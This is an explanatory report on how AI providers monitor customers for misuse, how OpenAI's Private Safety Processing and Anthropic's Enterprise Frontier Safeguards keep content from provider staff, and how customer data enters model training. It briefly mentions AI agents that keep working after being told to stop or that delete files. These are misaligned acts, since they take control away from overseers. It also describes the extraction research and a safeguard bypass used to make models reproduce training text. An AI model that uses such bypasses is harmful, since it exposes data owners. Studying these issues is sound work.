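When a provider confirms that a customer is dangerous, it can close the account, and it may also have to decide whether to warn someone. US law requires providers to report images of child sexual abuse. Anthropic made 14,825 reports of child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, 12,614 of them from matching uploads against known images. Providers have much more discretion over whether to report customers who write about violence.

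On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged messages about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to alert Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the messages didn't show the credible and imminent threat that its policy required for alerting them. It contacted the police after the shooting.

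In this case, OpenAI's software flagged the messages and people read them eight months before the attack. Longer retention would not have helped, because the failure was in deciding what to do with the information.

There were reasons for OpenAI's threshold. People write violent fiction, vent their anger and ask about crimes in the news. A company that reported every alarming conversation would send police to many people who posed no threat, and some users in distress would stop confiding in a chatbot. But a test of imminence works best for someone who is about to act, and this attack was still months away. Staff reading a chat log also know very little about its writer. Local police could check whether the person had access to guns or had worried other people, but OpenAI could not.

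The ban may have made the danger harder to detect. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that the suspect had opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the suspect's name became public. It also said that it had loosened its criteria for contacting the police and would have reported the original account under the new ones. Looser criteria will lead to police reports about more people like the suspect, but also about more innocent people. Judging the change would require knowing how many reports OpenAI makes and how many involve real threats.

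### What providers can't see and outsiders can't check

Open-weight models are a larger blind spot for providers than ZDR traffic, though providers discuss ZDR traffic more. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file needed to run it, so anyone can download the model and use it on their own computers without sending the developer anything. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese researcher who ran such a model on an internal network, alongside Claude, while building software to plan attacks on air defences. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked offline, so banning its accounts didn't end its programme.

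The provider's ordinary monitoring similarly cannot cover a model on a government's classified network. Only staff with security clearance could look for misuse there, and only if the contract gave them access. Government users may include some of the people most able to cause harm, but a provider is likely to know less about them than about a small business with a standard API account.

Attackers also move between providers. The platform that served the life scientists sent a competitor's model prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic loses sight of an influence campaign when the operator publishes the text elsewhere, and then depends on public reporting and other companies' data to learn whether anyone read it.

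Outsiders can check some of the companies' claims. The September report lists network addresses and domain names that security teams can search for in their own records. In July, Microsoft had separately described the trick Russian hackers used to infect devices through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic's case against a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from outside investigators, who confirmed the identities of the people involved.

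In most cases, though, the company that holds the records also chooses which ones to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel, not typical, so nobody can use them to estimate how common misuse is or how often its staff open an innocent customer's conversations. The accusations of copying are even harder to test, because the evidence is mainly metadata that only Anthropic and a few partners have seen. Anthropic has promised to show its threat reports to the US government before publishing them, but has not offered to do the same for the companies it accuses.

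## Safety monitoring that keeps content from the provider's staff

Anthropic's 30-day rule put a month of customers' prompts on Anthropic's servers, and many companies in regulated industries couldn't accept that. They told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data means notifying their own customers and updating contracts. Many also work under rules that limit who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

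OpenAI and Anthropic responded within two weeks of each other in late summer 2026, OpenAI with Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). In both systems, software still compares many requests over time, but the provider's employees don't read them, and the customer can keep the text in its own storage. Both systems are for approved business customers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, PSP changes nothing for people on ChatGPT's consumer plans.

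### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Suppose the insurer's security team spends a week using an OpenAI model to look for weaknesses in the insurer's own website. The checks that OpenAI already runs under zero data retention (ZDR) first assess each request separately. PSP adds software that reads related requests together and looks for repeated probing of the model's safeguards, accounts that seem to be working together, threats disguised as routine research, and AI agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop.

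When the software finds a risk, the insurer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity, such as "hacking, high". OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account.

Under ZDR with PSP, the text stays in storage that the customer controls and must set up first. Under Private Retention, which OpenAI can substitute for ZDR on particular models, the text stays in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. Private Retention is available on only three of OpenAI's endpoints (Chat Completions, Responses and Decisions), while ZDR is available on 13. OpenAI's API guide lists no separate time limit for the encrypted logs, so the general 30-day limit for abuse-monitoring logs appears to apply.

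It is less clear which requests the system records. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*, describes a monitor that, once triggered, logs interactions and then analyses them across sessions. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep a sample of unflagged requests, which matters because a plan split into harmless-looking pieces may never trigger a flag. If OpenAI sampled 5% of requests, a plan spread over 40 of them would leave two in the log on average, probably too few to reveal it. OpenAI's API guide doesn't give the sample size.

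OpenAI promises that when it stores the text, it will encrypt it with keys that the customer controls and that OpenAI's staff have no copy of. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* explains how this works in an existing product, Enterprise Key Management. The customer keeps a master key in its own cloud account. That key encrypts a set of smaller keys, which OpenAI uses to encrypt the content. To read a record, OpenAI sends the encrypted smaller key to the customer's key service, gets back the decrypted key, and uses it to decrypt the record.

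In that design OpenAI never sees the master key, but its systems see the text each time the customer's key service grants a request. The customer can cut off access by setting the service to refuse. If PSP handles keys the same way, OpenAI's machines can read the records, but the insurer can stop them, and can see when they read the records if it logs requests to its key service. OpenAI's rules for Private Retention also allow human review where the law requires it, so OpenAI must expect to be able to open some of these logs.

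To appeal, the insurer looks up the alert in its own records, finds the employee and the prompts behind it, and decides whether to send that information to OpenAI. It can also share records to explain legitimate work or to help investigate confirmed abuse. If it shares nothing, OpenAI's staff have only the category, the severity and the account's metadata.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

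Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September 2026, after working on it with more than 100 customers and talking to every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Customers choose which of its three controls to turn on. They can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypt it with their own keys, and restrict review to software. Turning on only the storage control apparently doesn't rule out review by Anthropic's staff.

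With all three on, the prompts and responses go to the customer's storage after Claude answers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the transfer is complete. Anthropic's software then examines a rolling window of this traffic, in which new requests replace old ones. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials.

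Reports differ on how long the customer must keep the data. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, the 30-day requirement stays and only the storage location changes. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data* reported that customers will store the data under their own retention policies. Both could be true if 30 days is a minimum.

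When the software detects a possible threat, it creates a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect it from the company's cloud storage or through an API, and feed it into the system that gathers its other security alerts. The team then looks up the conversations. Anthropic doesn't use the data to train models or classifiers.

Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, described the arrangement in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." But on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards instead of Anthropic, and the data never leaves that company's environment. An insurer that uses Claude through Bedrock would therefore be trusting Amazon to operate the monitor.

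Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing, reading and transferring the data. The bill should be small for text. A million requests of half a megabyte each would fill 500 gigabytes, which costs tens of dollars a month to store.

Anthropic's temporary ZDR option for the Fable models covers only internal applications, so it might suit the insurer's developers but probably not a claims assistant that talks to policyholders. While a customer uses it, Anthropic has no stored prompts from that customer and can't make the comparisons that the 30-day rule was supposed to allow. Anthropic may consider internal use by vetted companies low-risk, or it may have decided that losing those companies would cost too much.

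The rollout began in late November. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported on 24 November that the first customers had the system. A public beta was open by the next day. The beta covered Anthropic's own platform, its version on Amazon's cloud, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with support for Microsoft Foundry still to come. Anthropic had also promised EFS for Claude Code and its Enterprise chat plan, but Pogorelec's list of places where EFS was available included neither.

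| | OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | OpenAI: Private Retention with PSP | Anthropic: EFS, all controls on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to use it | The customer, with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI, for particular models, with written notice | The customer, if eligible |
| Where the text is | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | The customer's own cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer, under OpenAI's August plan | The customer |
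| How long the text stays | No separate figure in the API guide | 30 days, OpenAI's general limit for abuse logs | 30 days, perhaps longer if the customer chooses |
| What the provider's staff learn from an alert | Category and severity | Category and severity | No prompts or responses; Anthropic's announcement doesn't say what else |
| Who investigates | The customer's staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
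| How to contest an alert | Share records with OpenAI | Share records with OpenAI | The customer clears false alarms; the announcement describes no separate appeal |
| State in December 2026 | Listed in the API guide | Listed in the API guide | Public beta; Microsoft Foundry to follow |

### Is this still zero retention?

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe these systems as compatible with zero data retention (ZDR), which is accurate if it means the provider stores nothing. But under ordinary ZDR, no copy of a plain text request has to exist anywhere after the answer. With PSP or EFS, the insurer must store its own prompts, including any policyholder's medical details and any password that a coding assistant picked up, and a thief who broke into that store would find them all together. This is a large change for an insurer that chose ZDR to avoid having such a record, but a small one if the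 insurer already logs its prompts.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that software still reads the text. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which suggests that Anthropic's software reads the records even when the customer owns the storage. When the article appeared in early September, neither company had published an independent audit or addressed whether someone suing the provider could obtain logs held by a customer.

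In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, considers the design entirely feasible because security tools have relied on derived signals for a generation, but he thinks the difficulty is verifying it. He also points out that a system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time. The alerts are part of that information, and nothing in OpenAI's description of PSP requires the company to delete them when the customer deletes the prompts.

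Disputed alerts are the hardest case because the customers with the strongest reasons to want this kind of privacy are likely to have the most trouble appealing. If OpenAI restricts the insurer's account because its security tests looked like an attack, the insurer can probably settle the matter by sending the transcripts. A law firm whose alert came from a client's criminal defence file may not be free to send anything, so it would have to accept the restriction or risk breaching its duty to the client.

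Anthropic concedes that having a person look at flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but argues that this person should work for the customer, whose staff already have the training and clearance to see the material. OpenAI similarly says that customers can investigate in their own systems and choose what to share. This works well when the customer is honest and the problem is a rogue employee, a stolen key or an AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions. In those cases the customer's staff also know far more about the situation than a reviewer at the provider would.

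Sending safety alerts to the customer works badly when the customer is the one misusing the service. The platform that hid life scientists' work from Anthropic behind a ZDR service was itself breaking the rules, so an alert would have gone to the operator responsible. A dishonest customer could also edit its records before sharing them. A provider could detect such edits by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each exchange, which wouldn't reveal the contents, but neither company's announcement mentions this check. Both systems therefore depend heavily on how carefully the provider decides who is eligible.

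If an attacker used keys stolen from several companies, each company's storage would hold only part of the attack. The provider could connect the parts by comparing alerts and metadata, but no investigator could read all the prompts together unless every company agreed to share them.

### Confidential computing

Customers could rely less on the provider's word if they could check which program reads their records. Confidential computing makes part of this possible by running the program in a trusted execution environment, a section of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the people who operate the machine can't read it. Remote attestation then lets someone elsewhere verify what is running there.

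1. As the protected program loads, the processor computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the software.
2. The processor signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer vouches for, and the server sends the signed report to the customer's software.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved versions.
4. If they match, it encrypts the data so that only the protected program can open it. If they don't match, it sends nothing.

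Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. It is the best-known example of a system designed to keep users' content from the provider's staff. An Apple device sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and researchers can inspect that software. The servers don't keep the request after answering it. Google has since built a similar system, Private AI Compute.

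Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes the company's own version, which must be optional and lets people stop others from using AI features on messages from their most sensitive chats. Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated in October 2026) covers protected hardware from both AMD and NVIDIA. The NVIDIA hardware matters because large models need graphics chips, and protecting only the main processor would leave the text exposed where the model runs.

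These systems mostly protect requests while a model answers them, but the same method could protect monitoring. If the monitor ran inside attested hardware, the insurer could confirm that the program reading its prompts can send out only a category and a severity. With 20 categories and four severity levels, an alert could take 80 values, or about six bits of information, so a curious employee could learn very little even from hundreds of alerts.

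Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues for this approach in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, saying that the technology can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Any update to the monitor changes its hash, so somebody has to approve the new version, and a company fighting hackers may want to change its detection rules every day. When the monitor fails, engineers can't open its memory to find out why.

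Customers can trust a hash only if someone has examined the software it identifies, but publishing the monitor's rules would show attackers how to avoid it. The provider could instead publish a small outer program that limits what can leave the protected area, and keep the classifier inside it secret. An outside auditor could examine the classifier. Customers would still have to trust the chipmaker, and a hardware flaw or an attacker with physical access to the server could defeat the protection.

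Attestation wouldn't settle disputed alerts either. It can show that the approved classifier raised the alert, but not that the classifier was right.

*Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, a 2025 dissertation, combines this kind of hardware with multi-party computation for language models and for searching private documents. Multi-party computation divides a calculation among several computers so that none of them sees the whole input. It removes the need to trust one chipmaker, but it is far slower than ordinary computing, so it is more practical for small tasks than for long conversations with a frontier model.

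### Removing the sensitive parts first

A customer can also mask personal details before sending text to a provider. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks these details. Its weights are public, so a company can run it on its own machines. The insurer could replace a policyholder's name with "PERSON_1" and the policy number with "ID_1", keep a list of the substitutions, and put the real details back into the answer it receives.

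Redaction tools miss some identifying details, and they are more likely to miss at least one in a long document. If a tool caught 98% of identifying details and a claims file contained 50, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Redaction also makes some tasks impossible. A model can't check whether two claims came from the same address if the software has replaced both addresses with the same generic label. It can if the software gives each address its own code, but then anyone who holds the records can link the claims too.

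Even perfect masking of personal details leaves business information in place. An insurer's formula for pricing flood cover contains no personal data, so a filter for such data would leave it unchanged. An insurance claim can also identify someone without naming them, for example if it concerns the only lighthouse in a small town. A filter for personal data might also miss passwords and access keys.

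Redaction leaves most safety monitoring intact, since a request to write malicious software looks much the same without the sender's name. But it can hide patterns across sessions. If an attacker's software replaced each target company's name with a new placeholder in every session, the provider would find it harder to see that 20 sessions involved the same victim.

### Running the model oneself

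An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use it without sending the prompt, the request metadata or the schema to any outside company, and no contract term or policy change can alter that. The insurer still has to check its other software, because a coding assistant may still send telemetry to its maker, and a web search sends the query to the search provider. If the insurer rents the computers, the cloud company may be able to read the data on them, unless they use the protected hardware described above.

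The cost depends mainly on the model's size. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 700 gigabytes of memory just to load, which takes at least five specialised chips with 150 gigabytes each. The insurer pays for those chips at night and at weekends too. A much smaller model may fit on one chip and be good enough to sort claims letters, though not to repair a complicated program. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their most capable models, so a company that wants to use those models has to send its requests to the developer or to a cloud company that hosts them.

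Self-hosting also ends provider monitoring, so nobody outside the insurer would notice a thief using its system or an agent deleting policy files. The insurer could run its own classifiers over its logs, and a large one with a security team might do it well. A small firm probably wouldn't, and a group planning an attack would have no reason to monitor itself. The insurer could also combine the two methods, keeping medical claims on a local model and sending the renewal-date bug to a hosted one, provided that its staff and software reliably keep the two kinds of work apart.

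## Training models on customer data

Some companies let a provider store their prompts for a month and scan them for misuse, but won't let it train on them. The stored prompts expire, and few people can open them. Other customers would also use a model trained on those prompts, and the provider couldn't easily remove one customer's text from it.

### How a conversation becomes training material

Suppose the insurer's developer fixed the renewal-date bug on a personal account that allows training. The provider first has to decide whether to use the session. It leaves out accounts that have opted out, and it would normally discard duplicates, spam and conversations too short or confused to be useful for training. Providers publish little about how they choose from the rest.

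Software then removes personal details. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* mentions "steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in training data. Anthropic automatically filters or obscures sensitive data, and GitHub de-identifies or aggregates data when it can. None of the three gives an error rate. Their filters probably have the same weaknesses as the redaction tools described earlier, which can miss passwords and leave business information in place.

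The simplest way to use the cleaned session is to train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 3.9 for a probability of 2% and about 1.6 for 20%, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total. Developers often count only the penalties on the assistant's half of a chat, but a coding assistant's answers repeat a lot of the customer's code, so the model is still trained to predict that code.

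The provider can also train on the developer's reactions. Someone who rejects one suggestion and accepts another shows a preference between the two, and someone who edits a suggestion before accepting it shows a preference for the edited version. A separate reward model can learn from many such pairs to score answers. In the standard method, the chance that a user prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores, so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. The provider then trains the main model to write answers that score well.

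The provider can also use the session for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the results. The provider restores the project to its state before the fix, gives the model the developer's original sentence, and runs the failing test after each attempt. If four of 16 attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so training strengthens the steps in each successful attempt with a weight of 0.75 and weakens those in each failed attempt with a weight of 0.25.

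Agent sessions suit this method because the test easily shows whether the work succeeded, without a human judge. A chat about how to word a condolence letter has no such test. However, a transcript may not contain enough to rebuild the project, since an assistant opens only some of the project's files. OpenAI has a separate Codex setting that allows training on "full environments", and turning off training in ChatGPT doesn't change it.

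*Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy* reports that GitHub's models improved after it trained them on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot, and that users accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. GitHub published no figures.

### Current defaults and the routes around them

Providers generally train on data from personal accounts unless the user objects, but use data from business accounts only if the customer agrees. The table gives the defaults in late 2026.

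| Provider | Personal accounts | Free API use | Paid API use | Business plans | What gets around the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out | Doesn't train | Doesn't train (since 1 March 2023) | Doesn't train | Thumbs ratings; Codex setting for full environments; API data sharing |
| Anthropic | Trains if the user's setting allows it | Same terms as paid use | Doesn't train | Doesn't train | Feedback; safety flags on personal accounts; Development Partner Program |
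| Google | Gemini app: trains unless the user turns off Keep Activity | Trains, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | Doesn't train | Doesn't train | Feedback |
| GitHub Copilot | Trains unless the user opts out (since 24 April 2026) | No such service | No such service | Doesn't train | Private code that Copilot reads while in use |

Of the ways customer data can enter training, the feedback button is the easiest to overlook. If a user who has opted out of training rates one ChatGPT answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. A developer who clicks thumbs down on a bad bug fix could therefore allow OpenAI to train on a password that the assistant read earlier in the conversation. Ratings on personal Claude accounts have the same effect.

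When a user allows training, Anthropic can use the whole conversation and data from its Chrome extension. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company also uses chats that its systems flag for safety review, including to train models for its Safeguards team. It excludes incognito chats, as well as raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies that content into the chat.

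API customers can also choose to share their data. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes the rewards, which include free evaluation runs, cheaper use of some customised models and, for eligible accounts, free tokens. The larger free allowance is a million tokens a day on OpenAI's bigger models and ten million on its smaller ones. A million tokens covers about eight calls, or roughly one instruction, at the call size that Zhu and colleagues measured in coding assistants.

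Only the owner of an API account can turn on sharing, and customers with zero data retention can't join. The owner must have permission to share the data, and OpenAI asks customers to leave out anything confidential. The insurer still has reason to ask its software suppliers about this setting. A small company that processes claims letters through OpenAI's API could turn on sharing to cut its bill, and neither the insurer nor its policyholders would see any difference in the product.

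Google's right to use Gemini API content to improve its products depends on whether the service is paid. Its March 2024 terms let it use any content that developers sent through the API for this purpose. By May, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) separated unpaid from paid services, and Google promised not to use paid prompts or responses this way. Reviewers may read unpaid content after Google disconnects it from the developer's account, and Google tells developers not to submit anything sensitive.

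At first, whether Google could train on a developer's prompts depended on whether it was charging for that particular use. Under a 2025 version of the rule, activating a billing account puts all of a developer's use under the paid terms, including the free quota. Google may therefore train on a free prompt from a developer without an active billing account, but not on the same prompt from a developer with one. The same split applied to Google's coding assistant, Gemini CLI. According to a 2025 notice, Google might train on the code of people who signed in with a personal Google account or an unpaid API key.

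A company's data can also reach a training set through its customers' accounts. Suppose the insurer builds an app that works inside ChatGPT, and a policyholder uses it to look up a claim. Under OpenAI's terms for such apps, OpenAI's agreement with the policyholder covers the insurer's reply. If the policyholder has a personal account and hasn't opted out, OpenAI may use the reply to improve its services, regardless of the insurer's API contract.

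### Disputes over changed terms

The early disputes involved workplace software. In March 2023, the video-call company Zoom gave itself broad rights to use customer data for machine learning. Few people noticed until August, when the website Stack Diary drew attention to the new terms and customers objected that Zoom could train on their meetings. Within days, Zoom rewrote them to rule out training its own or other companies' AI models on customers' audio, video and chats.

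In May 2024, customers of the chat service Slack found that its privacy principles let it analyse their messages and files to develop machine-learning models. To opt out, an administrator had to email the company. Slack replied that it used these models for tasks such as ranking search results and recommending channels or emoji, and that it didn't train generative models on customer data. It clarified the page but still included customers by default and required an email to opt out.

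A lawsuit against LinkedIn in January 2025 showed how hard it is for outsiders to check whether a company uses customer data to train AI models. A paying customer alleged that LinkedIn had shared private messages with other companies for AI training. The customer dropped the case about a week later, after LinkedIn provided evidence that it hadn't.

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user opted in or sent the chat as feedback, or if its safety systems flagged the chat. New terms announced that month let it train on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless the user turned training off. The update also added device location to the data that Anthropic collects automatically, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), a post for the terms-tracking project Open Terms Archive.

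Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to decide by 8 October, extended from 28 September, to keep using Claude. Critics objected to the pop-up's design, which had a large "Accept" button and a smaller training switch that was already on, so anyone who clicked the button without reading further agreed to training. *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) also offered some theories about Anthropic's motives, which the company had not explained beyond its announcement.

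Anthropic also extended storage. It now keeps chats for up to five years if users allow training, compared with 30 days if they refuse. The five-year rule covers new chats and any old chat the user resumes, including its earlier messages. Anthropic won't use deleted conversations in future training. It also keeps feedback for up to five years, even from users who refused training. The change is still in effect and doesn't apply to commercial customers.

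GitHub followed in 2026. According to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), it had previously said that it didn't train on data from any Copilot plan. On 25 March, it announced that it would start training on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans on 24 April. The data includes prompts, code near the cursor, file names, repository structure, and suggestions the user accepted or changed. GitHub may share all of this with Microsoft, its owner, but not with outside model companies for their own training.

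GitHub argued that its approach matches industry practice. Doolpa's *GitHub Begins Training Copilot on Free and Pro User Data* (2026) reported that developers on Hacker News and Reddit called the opt-out a "dark pattern", a design that steers people into a choice they might not otherwise make. The change took effect on schedule. GitHub kept earlier opt-outs in place, and heise online's *Only with opt-out* reported that students and teachers with free Pro plans were exempt.

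GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files, but it may train on private code that Copilot reads while someone is working. For a developer who uses Copilot all day, the promise protects less code over time, as Copilot reads more of the project. GitHub excludes repositories that belong to an enterprise account, so the insurer's code would not be used for training there. A developer who copied that code into a personal repository and used a personal plan would expose it to training.

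Some employers responded with their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal plans on university code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval.

The Grok Build uploads of July 2026 involved business code more directly, but the published evidence doesn't show whether xAI trained on the files before promising to delete them.

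### The FTC's warnings

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, published two warnings about such changes in early 2024. In January, it told companies that sell access to models that they must keep their promises about customer data wherever they made them, including in advertising. A company that promised not to train on customer data could break the law by training on it "directly or through workarounds". The warning covered business customers as well as consumers.

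In February, the FTC warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it began using customers' data for AI training and told them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. It cited its case against Gateway Learning, the company behind *Hooked on Phonics*, which had changed its privacy policy to allow it to share customers' data without telling them. The FTC made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company in 2023.

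Neither Anthropic's change nor GitHub's fits the February description well. Both companies announced their changes weeks ahead and notified users directly, and Anthropic limited its change to new and resumed chats. The January warning is harder for them to answer because it refers to "affirmative express consent" for new uses of consumer data. A switch that is already on, or a setting the user must find, is weak evidence of such consent.

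The warnings are blog posts by FTC staff, so they explain how the agency might apply existing law but don't create new rules. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* argued at the time that the February warning came late because companies such as Google had already changed their policies. The FTC's leadership changed in 2025, and the agency removed about 300 posts on AI, consumer protection and technology companies.

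In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning AI companies not to bury important disclosures in their terms of service, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The statement concerns systems that pursue goals other than the user's, so it doesn't settle how the agency would treat training on customer data.

### What "not used for training" covers

Business customers rely mostly on their contracts. Anthropic's Commercial Terms and the May 2025 version of the OpenAI Services Agreement, the contracts of the two largest independent providers, use different wording.

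| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What does the provider promise? | It "may not train models on Customer Content" | It won't use the content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees |
| What else may it do with the content? | Exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the terms | Provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse |
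| May it use feedback? | Yes, without obligation to the customer | Yes, "without restriction or compensation" |
| Which document wins a conflict? | The Service Specific Terms | The order form, then the service-specific terms |
| Can it change the promise? | Yes, with 30 days' notice, but not retroactively | Yes, with 30 days' notice if it considers the change material; order forms already signed mostly keep the old terms |
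| What if it breaks the promise on purpose? | Damages stop at 12 months' fees, as far as the law allows | The 12-month limit doesn't apply to wilful misconduct |

OpenAI's promise covers more than Anthropic's, because a company can improve a product without training a model. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* contained the same promise without the exception for customers who agree. Anthropic's ban on training is shorter and easier to apply, but its Service Specific Terms let Anthropic train on what a customer submits if the customer turns on Development Partner Mode.

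A large customer signing with OpenAI should put any training ban in the order form, because that document overrides the others. Feedback needs attention in both contracts, because neither makes clear whether "feedback" means only the comment or also the conversation attached to it.

These promises often make an exception for safety classifiers. Anthropic reserves the right to train on flagged chats from personal accounts even after the user opts out. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that allows this to detect harmful content, enforce policies or "advance our safety research". The last purpose could cover far more than a classifier. In 2024, Anthropic described a narrower practice of using flagged text to improve its abuse detection but not its main models, according to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024).

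For business customers, Anthropic's wording appears to rule out training classifiers on their data, since a classifier is a model and the ban makes no exception for safety. OpenAI's wording is less clear, because training a fraud classifier on customers' prompts would help to "prevent abuse", which the agreement allows, but would arguably also improve the service, which it forbids.

A ban on training doesn't cover evaluation sets, the fixed collections of tasks that developers use to compare models. If a provider tested two new models on the insurer's renewal-date bug and released the one that fixed it, the insurer's data would have affected the product even though no model had trained on it. OpenAI's promise not to use customer data to "develop or improve" its services covers this better than Anthropic's ban on training, and Anthropic's customers would have to rely on the confidentiality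 clause. OpenAI's data-sharing programme lists evaluation as a use of shared data, which suggests that the company thinks evaluation requires customers' consent.

Product analytics mostly fall outside these promises because they use metadata. Google's 2024 terms for the paid Gemini API ruled out using prompts and responses to improve products, but its general privacy policy still covered token counts, crash reports and records of triggered safety filters.

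Derived data is the least settled case. Both agreements define customer content as inputs and outputs, and neither definition mentions summaries, labels or embeddings that a provider computes from them. If a provider's bulk analysis showed that many businesses were automating sales emails, the provider could write thousands of artificial sales tasks and train on those without using any customer's words. The training clause would then matter less than whether a summary of confidential text is itself confidential. A customer could avoid this ambiguity by adding "and data derived from it" to the contract's definition.

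### Whether a model can repeat a customer's text

Customers mainly fear that a model will repeat their text to someone else. Models can reproduce parts of their training data. For a study published in 2021, Carlini and colleagues generated text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and checked 1,800 samples that looked memorised against its training data. They found 604 memorised passages, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

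Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, it began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of that data, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

Newer models can memorize much longer passages. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues published *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave four commercial models the start of a book and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel nearly word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards by trying many variations of the request. GPT-4.1 stopped continuing the text after 4%.

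These results don't transfer directly to chats, because famous books appear in training data many times. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Most private conversations happen only once, so a model is far less likely to repeat them.

Coding sessions may be an exception, because assistants resend the conversation with nearly every call. If a provider treated each request as a separate training example, the same password would appear many times in the training data. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues extracted an 87-character string that appeared ten times in a single document and nowhere else. A provider can largely prevent this repetition by keeping only the final version of each session, though a configuration file that 30 coworkers open would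 still produce 30 copies.

Conversations also tend to enter training late, when developers teach a model how to behave, and models can repeat that material too. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, from October 2025, Barbero and colleagues prompted open models with the markers that normally come before a user's message. The models produced close copies of examples from their late-stage training, including reinforcement learning exercises. The researchers could confirm the matches because those datasets were public.

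An outsider attacking a commercial model would lack that check, so they couldn't tell a real policyholder's name from an invented one. A leaked password is easier to confirm, because the attacker can try it. None of these experiments recovered a private customer's conversation from a commercial chatbot, but they show that a provider can't rule out its models retaining the data it trains them on.

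A model can also pass on a customer's know-how without copying any text. If it learned from the insurer's sessions that a particular combination of roof age and rainfall predicts flood claims well, it might suggest that combination to a rival insurer. Extraction experiments wouldn't detect this, and the insurer would struggle to prove where the idea came from.

### Why removal after training is hard

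A provider can find and delete a stored chat, but a trained model has no separate entry for it. Each training example slightly changes a very large number of the model's internal values, and later examples change them again. The only certain way to remove one chat's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for every deletion request.

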